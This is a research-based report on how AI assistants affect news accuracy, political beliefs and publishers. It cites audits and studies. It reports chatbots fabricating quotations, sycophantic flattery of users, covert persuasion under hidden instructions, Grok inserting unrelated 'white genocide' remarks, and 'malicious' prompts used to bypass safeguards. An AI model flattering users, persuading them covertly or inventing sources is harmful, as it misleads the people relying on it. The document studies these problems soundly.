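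Answers that link to sources can still contain false claims. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike, the reply included a quotation from the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. According to a paper from Washington University in St. Louis mentioned by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, had no support in the cited sources, although only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated. Other answers are out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was pope. He had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply.

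An assistant may retrieve an unreliable page when it searches for an answer. Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about a petition against Taiwan's president by citing AmigoNews.net, which falsely reported eight million signatures. French government investigators say that Chinese state media employees run the site, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In NPR's experiment, ChatGPT handled a question about the petition better and pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Sometimes users ask for an unreliable source themselves. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three of six chatbots supplied full summaries with links when Reporters Without Borders requested news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

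Good newspapers can also publish false claims. In June 2025, the Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au repeated a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, the airline involved, said none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found chatbots presenting the story as fact. Someone using an ordinary search engine would probably have believed it too.

#### When there is nothing good to find

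If someone invents a story that a small-town mayor was bribed and posts it on six websites, those six pages may be everything the web contains about the bribe, because newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. An assistant that summarises its sources faithfully will then repeat the lie. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists exploit such gaps in coverage.

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected a false story 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checker had addressed it, and 76% of the time if none had (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The models therefore failed more than three times as often without a fact-check. Fact-checkers probably choose stories that other journalists are also covering, so their articles may not explain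 the whole gap.

Publishers widen the gaps when they keep assistants out. In 2024, NewsGuard found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access their content. Paywalled articles may rank high in a Google search but rarely appear in chatbots' answers, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Leading chatbots also repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%), which NewsGuard links to the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin.

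Some people publish pages meant more for assistants than for human readers. A website that hardly anyone visits can reach a large audience if chatbots retrieve it. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of sites, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Political campaigns also write for chatbots, openly and legally. WTOP reports that US campaigns now post much more detailed policy positions because the wording appears in chatbots' answers.

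#### When the source is right and the answer is wrong

An assistant can cite a reliable page and still misreport what it says. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the article it cited named her. Readers are unlikely to notice such errors, because the link is real and leads to a reputable site.

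### Ordinary news questions

The EBU and BBC study is the best evidence on everyday questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The organisers drew the questions from what audiences search for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", kept those that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not try to trick the assistants.

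The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

The study's best-known result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, though not necessarily a false claim. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. An answer with no direct link fell into this category even if everything in it was true. Gemini accounted for much of the problem, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants together.

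About 20% of answers had a significant inaccuracy, including misquotations, which is the figure closest to an error rate. The four assistants were almost equal on this measure, at 18% to 22%. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing.

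Parts of the test's design probably improved the assistants' results. Many of the broadcasters normally block the assistants but lifted the blocks for the test, and the press had covered the subject of every question well. But each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few real users do this, and it may have caused some of the errors. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were news.

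The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between its two sets of results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were fairly small, at 362 and 237 answers.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and both models are now old. Today's rates may well be lower, but nobody has repeated the study.

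### Questions about known falsehoods

NewsGuard's regular audits are harder because every prompt concerns a false claim. In the August 2025 round, the company tested ten chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading at the time, using three prompts for each claim. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes the prompts as a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malicious" prompt meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot could repeat the claim, refuse to answer or correct it.

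NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares this round with the one a year earlier. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline is accurate, but the chatbots also corrected false claims more often. By 2025 they searched the web and answered every prompt, including those they would previously have refused, and got some of these right and others wrong. Even among only the prompts they answered, the share of false replies rose clearly, from 26% to 35%.

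Scores for single chatbots are less reliable because each is based on only 30 prompts, ten claims in three versions each. The Decoder reports a score of 10% for Claude, which is three bad answers, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports 47% for Perplexity, which is fourteen. One more bad answer would add over three points to either score.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an overall rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. The apparent improvement may reflect a change in the claims tested, because NewsGuard follows whatever is circulating and some months' falsehoods are easier to spot than others.

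The malicious prompts also measure something different from the rest, because a propagandist who gets a chatbot to write a false article is not misled by it, although later readers may be. In 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on pro-Kremlin falsehoods using only prompts worded as a typical user would word them. Claude repeated the falsehoods 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media in every case.

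Some products do much worse on particular subjects. NewsGuard found that Mistral's Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time, and that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China claims 53% of the time.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who do not ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, but few audits test both. NPR and NewsGuard tested both in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

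Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. NPR also collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, along with any AI summaries the first three showed above their results. The table combines NPR's findings with the counts Abu-Fadel gives.

| Tool | Responses | Left the falsehood unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| Search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
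| AI summaries | 62 | more than 15% |

The 7% covers only complete failures. NPR counted an answer as a success if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard, and nearly one in five was muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It mentioned that it had found no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

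NPR was also lenient with the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine links that repeated it and one that didn't passed. Someone who clicked on the first link could still have been misled.

The search engine average includes Yandex, which few Americans use. If Yandex had caused 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots. The test also covered only 15 stories, all in English. The test is good evidence that chatbots with web access handle foreign propaganda no worse than search engines do, and weaker evidence that they handle it better.

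The poor result for AI summaries depends heavily on the product. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly corrected the falsehood, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to correct it. Since far more people use Google, the average result is probably worse than what a typical searcher sees.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. It had already updated some of the responses, and the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Companies can therefore fix their answers to the exact questions in an audit without fixing the underlying problem, so asking those questions again reveals little. Products also change for other reasons. In a study of election answers described by CyberScoop, Google's AI switched from written summaries to plain links between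 the first and second rounds.

### Partisan sources in answers to US voters

In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts reported in Politico that chatbots often cite partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Journalists call these "pink slime" sites. The analysts chose six on the left and six on the right, and wrote questions based on the sites' recent coverage of candidates and issues in the midterm elections. They counted how many of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited one of the sites.

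Chatbots cited partisan sites in 81 answers (48.2%), according to the extract in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). ChatGPT cited them most often (70.8%) and Grok least (29.2%). In 13 answers, the text cited no other source. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

The analysts deliberately asked about things the sites had covered, so this figure is not the share of all election answers that rely on such sites. In a small local race, few others may have written anything. The analysts also counted citations rather than false statements, so an answer that took a candidate's correct age from a partisan site would count. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the left-leaning sites also publish far more. The audit does show that a partisan site can easily become a source when there is little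 other coverage, and that chatbots almost never warn the reader.

Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four chatbots, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author was one of the experts. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, and a single wrong detail in a long answer counted as one. The other failures concerned slant or choice of sources, on which experts can reasonably disagree.

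All these audits are also weakened by the possibility that different users get different answers to the same question. MIT researchers studying this for elections told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias.

### Why an error rate is not a measure of harm

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who sent Claude a photo of her ballot, which had dozens of local contests. Even if Claude got some things wrong, Taylor may have ended up better informed than she would have been otherwise, depending on whether she would have read an official voter guide, trusted a leaflet or guessed.

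The net effect of an assistant on what people believe is

extra false beliefs = *N* × (*e*₁*b*₁ − *e*₂*b*₂).

People ask *N* questions. The assistant answers a share *e*₁ of them wrongly, and a share *b*₁ of readers believe a wrong answer. For the source they would have used instead, these shares are *e*₂ and *b*₂. Most audits measure only *e*₁.

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the first, people ask an assistant for the postal vote deadline when they would otherwise have looked at their county's website. In the second, they ask about a rumour they have heard about a candidate, and would otherwise have relied on social media.

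| | Voting deadline | Rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assistant: wrong × believed | 5% × 60% = 3% | 10% × 60% = 6% |
| Other source: wrong × believed | 0.5% × 90% = 0.45% | 30% × 40% = 12% |
| Effect of the assistant | 25,500 more people misled | 60,000 fewer people misled |

The assistant is wrong about the rumour twice as often as about the deadline, yet it does good with the rumour. It does harm with the deadline because an excellent source was already available. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots get voting facts wrong.

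NPR's experiment is unusual in giving error rates for both chatbots (about 6.7%) and search results (15%). On questions like those, chatbots would mislead more people than search engines only if readers were more than 2.25 times as likely to believe a chatbot's error as a false page of search results. Readers may well trust chatbots somewhat more. Just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, according to the BBC, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But if more than 44% of readers believe a false page of search results, chatbots could not mislead more people even if every reader believed their errors.

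The same reasoning applies to refusals, which send the reader to another source. NewsGuard found that chatbots went from 18% false answers and 31% refusals to 35% false answers and no refusals. If people believe every source equally and the claims were equally hard in both years, the change reduced the number of people misled only if the other source would have been wrong more than 55% of the time (17 ÷ 31). That seems unlikely for most news questions, so the older, more cautious chatbots probably misled fewer people about these claims, though they were also less useful to anyone with an ordinary question.

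The formula counts all false beliefs equally, although a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting and a wrong birthplace for Elon Musk does little harm. It also doesn't account for who is misled. If 30,000 people spread across the United States had the wrong deadline, they would be unlikely to change any election result. But if a widely used model gave the wrong deadline for a single county, most of those 30,000 could live there, and that might be enough to change who wins the county's election.

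## What assistants do to people's beliefs

An assistant that never says anything false can still change what a society believes. It may argue for one side, tell each user they are right, or give millions of people the same answer. Its users may also stop checking claims they used to check for one another.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

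People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards the position it argued for, compared with people who had no persuasive chat. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The table shows what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement, in points |
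|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict changes of opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of settings, a model made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation had about 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

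The number of claims mattered most for persuasion, and a model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of accurate ones. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When one model was told to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less so. In the same paper, a campaign video about college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3, one and a half times as much. A study in Nature, reported by Myers and Rosenbluth in the New York Times, found that chatbots were about four times as persuasive about presidential candidates as television ads were, but it took its figures for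 the ads from earlier experiments.

Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, paid them to prepare and let them choose the issues. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver.

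Most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had agreed to a political conversation, and most were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted the conversation, such as in a chat about jobs, and did not disclose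 that it was trying to persuade them.

Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.49 points.

The effects differ partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw its arguments, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Passing remarks are also much less persuasive than a conversation full of facts, and even users who saw the arguments moved by only about 0.09 points.

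Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could try harder to persuade its users, but they and outside auditors would then find out more easily.

The experiment tested one restrained instruction on one issue, and participants knew they were in a study. A determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If half of all voters used the same assistant and it made 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between the two would change by one percentage point.

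#### The 2026 midterms

Few Americans gave chatbots a chance to influence their vote. In mid-October, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). According to the Korean site Prism Agenda, 40% of these users wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote, which would be about 3% of all adults. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September, in which about one in 200 concerned elections or voting and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

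Campaigns can start conversations with voters. Some have used AI to do this by text, mostly to learn what voters cared about but sometimes to change their minds (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). A single campaign's system can hold thousands of conversations a day. The experiment with the hidden arguments provides little evidence about these texts, because the campaign raises the subject. Their effect depends on how many people reply and keep replying.

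### Correcting false beliefs

The same persuasive power can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

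Later trials support this result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Their own openly persuasive chat had a smaller effect (0.36). But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the developer or user tells the model to do.

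Assistants can also help people get on with each other. In a controlled experiment, an assistant suggested rewordings to people discussing a divisive topic, which improved their conversations and their commitment to democratic norms (*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023)). Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI slightly reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants among 1,108 US adults (*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*).

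Most people who ask an assistant about politics want information rather than an argument. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a survey in which 13% of eligible British voters said they had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. It also reports trials with 2,858 people, in which some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. Replacing a search with a chatbot would therefore make little difference to what such people know. The benefit would come from people who ask a chatbot about something they would never have looked up.

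### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people like being told they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also preferred its answers and trusted it more. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, which makes it an externality.

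Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how chatbots affect political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased, so they probably would not have corrected for its influence.

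Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, called the chatbot "a people pleaser" in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may come away more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

#### Why agreement divides people and a shared answer unites them

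In this invented example, half of a town rates a proposed bypass at 40 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 60. The table shows how different assistants would affect the two groups.

| Assistant | First group | Second group | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Agrees with each user and adds 5 points of conviction | 35 | 65 | 30 | 50 |
| Moves everyone a quarter of the way towards 50 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 | 50 |
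| Moves everyone a quarter of the way towards 70 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 15 | 55 |

An agreeable assistant widens the gap without changing the average, so a poll that reports only the average would not show the change. Giving everyone the same answer narrows the gap even when the answer is slanted, so someone who measures only polarisation would see the last assistant in the table as an improvement.

Personalisation can therefore change how an assistant argues for a position or which position it takes. The persuasion experiments gave models personal details to help them argue for a position the researchers had chosen, and this barely made them more persuasive. Personalisation may still be harmful when the assistant adapts the position itself to the user. The experiments on sycophancy are closer to that case, but they lasted only minutes. Nobody has shown that years with an agreeable assistant make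 a population more divided.

### The same answer for millions

Suppose 11 residents vote on whether the bypass would reduce traffic. Each has looked into it independently and has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is then right 92% of the time, because errors tend to cancel out. With 101 such residents, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If they all instead rely on one assistant that is right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many people vote.

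The effect occurs even when only some residents use the assistant. If four of the 11 rely on it, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If six do, they always form the majority and the figure falls to 70%, even though the other five are as careful as before. No resident has become worse informed, so the effect is systemic.

A good enough shared source is still better than many mediocre ones. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the residents would do slightly better by all following it than by voting independently. But nobody would disagree with it on the 5% of questions it got wrong, which is the usual danger of everyone relying on one source.

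A shared source also gives its owner unusual influence. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. This was too crude to go unnoticed, but a slightly slanted answer to a question people had actually asked would be harder to spot.

#### Evidence from writing

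So far, researchers have better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike than that it makes their beliefs more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but those stories also resembled one another more.

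AI suggestions can also make writing more uniform across cultures. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American participants in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans.

What people write can influence what they think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, their opinions should move in the same direction, though an experiment with one short post cannot show how far.

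Besides sharing errors, different companies' models often give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions, as Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). But people ask different questions and word them differently, and they still hear from friends, newspapers and teachers. The calculation with 11 residents is the extreme case in which the assistant replaces all these other sources.

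### When nobody checks

Checking an assistant's answer benefits more people than the person who checks it. Suppose an assistant tells 200 residents when the recycling centre closes, and it is wrong one time in ten. Each resident wastes 30 minutes on a trip if the answer is wrong, so the expected loss is 3 minutes per person. Looking the time up on the council's website takes 5 minutes. Nobody has a reason to spend 5 minutes to save 3, but if one resident checked and told the others, the group would save 600 minutes on average.

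Better assistants further weaken the incentive to check. A selfish resident would check only if the assistant were wrong more than one time in six (5 ÷ 30). For the group, a check is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than one time in 1,200 (5 ÷ 6,000). Between these two error rates, checking is a public good that each selfish resident would rather leave to someone else.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and adds that people can get stuck in it. In the model, the benefit of accepting answers unchecked is

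*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people who do so, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is what each person gains when one more person works the same way. Quality falls once *n* becomes large, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. But the effort stays low and *rn* keeps growing, so people may continue anyway. Careful people also come under pressure. A translator who checks every sentence will lose work to one who doesn't if clients can't tell the difference.

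Hila also describes better outcomes. A stubborn minority may keep checking, small groups can agree on standards, and institutions can require audits or a record of where each claim came from. The paper has no data, and its formula, which divides quality by effort, is only a rough guide. It would rate a medical answer that is half as good but takes a tenth of the time as five times better, and few patients would accept that.

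Some evidence suggests that people check AI's work too little. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), and those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its work. These are self-reports, and people may trust AI most on tasks where checking matters least. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people's sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), so they may not know which claims to check.

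But people also use assistants to check other sources. Among the Americans who used chatbots for election information, 71% wanted to know whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate, according to Prism Agenda. Assistants make checking faster, and in the recycling example they could cut the 5 minutes to a few seconds. Checking this way works well for rumours from social media, but badly if the original claim came from a similar model, because the second answer may contain the same mistake.

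### Whether people want false content

Sceptics such as Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits the influence of false content more than supply does. The internet already holds far more falsehoods than anybody could read, and most people see few of them. The small group who read many of them seek them out because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. If AI makes false articles cheaper to produce, most of the additional articles will therefore go unread.

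Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that political content of any kind has a limited audience. In an April poll by Verasight, about 56% of US adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). People who do bring politics to an assistant mostly want practical help. Looking for information, writing, and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

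The argument is much weaker for answers that people have asked for. Somebody who asks for the postal vote deadline doesn't want a false answer, but will get one if the assistant makes a mistake. About 40% of the Americans who used chatbots for election information asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, according to Prism Agenda. That is 3% of US adults, or more than 8 million people. If one in 50 got a wrong answer, more than 160,000 people would be misinformed. The true rate may be far lower, since the same article reports that States United found no factual errors in ChatGPT's or Google's answers in its 2026 test.

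Demand also offers little protection against slanted answers to users' own questions. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media more favourably. These users had raised the subject but had not asked to be persuaded. The instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income. More than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

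Some people do want to believe a falsehood, and for them the sceptics' argument depends on whether that falsehood is already in circulation. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked can find plenty of websites that agree. Someone who suspects that a neighbour is poisoning their cat used to have only friends to ask, and most friends would have had doubts. A sycophantic assistant can supply reasons for a suspicion that can't be found on any website.

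## What assistants do to the sources they draw on

Assistants get most of what they know from text that people wrote for other people. The knowledge commons is the freely readable part of it, such as encyclopedia articles, answers on forums and news reports. Its writers depend on readers. Readers bring newspapers money from advertisements and subscriptions, and they bring Wikipedia donations and new editors. An assistant that answers questions by itself may therefore cut off the supply of text it relies on:

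1. People publish articles and answers.
2. Assistants learn from them in training or find them by retrieval.
3. Readers stop at the assistant's reply and don't visit the site.
4. The site loses income, and its writers lose part of their audience.
5. They write less, so later answers have less to draw on.

Experiments show that readers click through to sources less often when an assistant answers their questions. The evidence that people then write less is strong for one programming forum and patchy elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that assistants' answers have become worse as a result.

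### Clicks with and without an AI summary

Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures but warns that they cannot establish whether the summaries caused the difference. Google adds summaries to some kinds of search more than others. Someone who searches for their bank by name will click on its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

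*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. In the latest version of the results, an Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, from about 0.6 to just under 0.4 per search, and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches. If the other searches also lead to about 0.6 clicks each, websites lost about a sixth of their clicks from Google overall.

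People did not spend longer on the sites they reached, although Google says the remaining clicks are of higher quality. People who saw Overviews also didn't rate their searches as easier or better than other participants did. All participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones may differ.

ChatGPT sends people to other websites less often than Google does. Using US desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The gap partly reflects what people use ChatGPT for, since someone who wants help with a cover letter doesn't need a website. Households also made fewer ordinary searches after they started using ChatGPT, with a drop of about 39% of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. But these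 households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the drop. When OpenAI gave existing users without an account access to web search, Shi and colleagues found no clear overall change in how often those users turned to ordinary search engines.

### What publishers have lost

Publishers' traffic figures show larger losses, but they combine the effects of several causes. Google sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visitors in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). US visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). However, November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, and August is usually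 a slow month for news. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, had a reason to present a worst case when it told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%.

Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of the fall in publishers' traffic. Publishers have also been losing readers who type in a newspaper's address or search for its name. AI summaries above the search results can't explain that loss, although some of these readers may now ask an assistant for the news.

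Lower traffic has started to cost companies money. The advertising company Teads told investors that page views across its network of publishers fell by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025, and that higher advertising prices did not make up for the drop. In April 2026, Bauer Media Group announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary, with the loss of 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three pressures. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported both cases.

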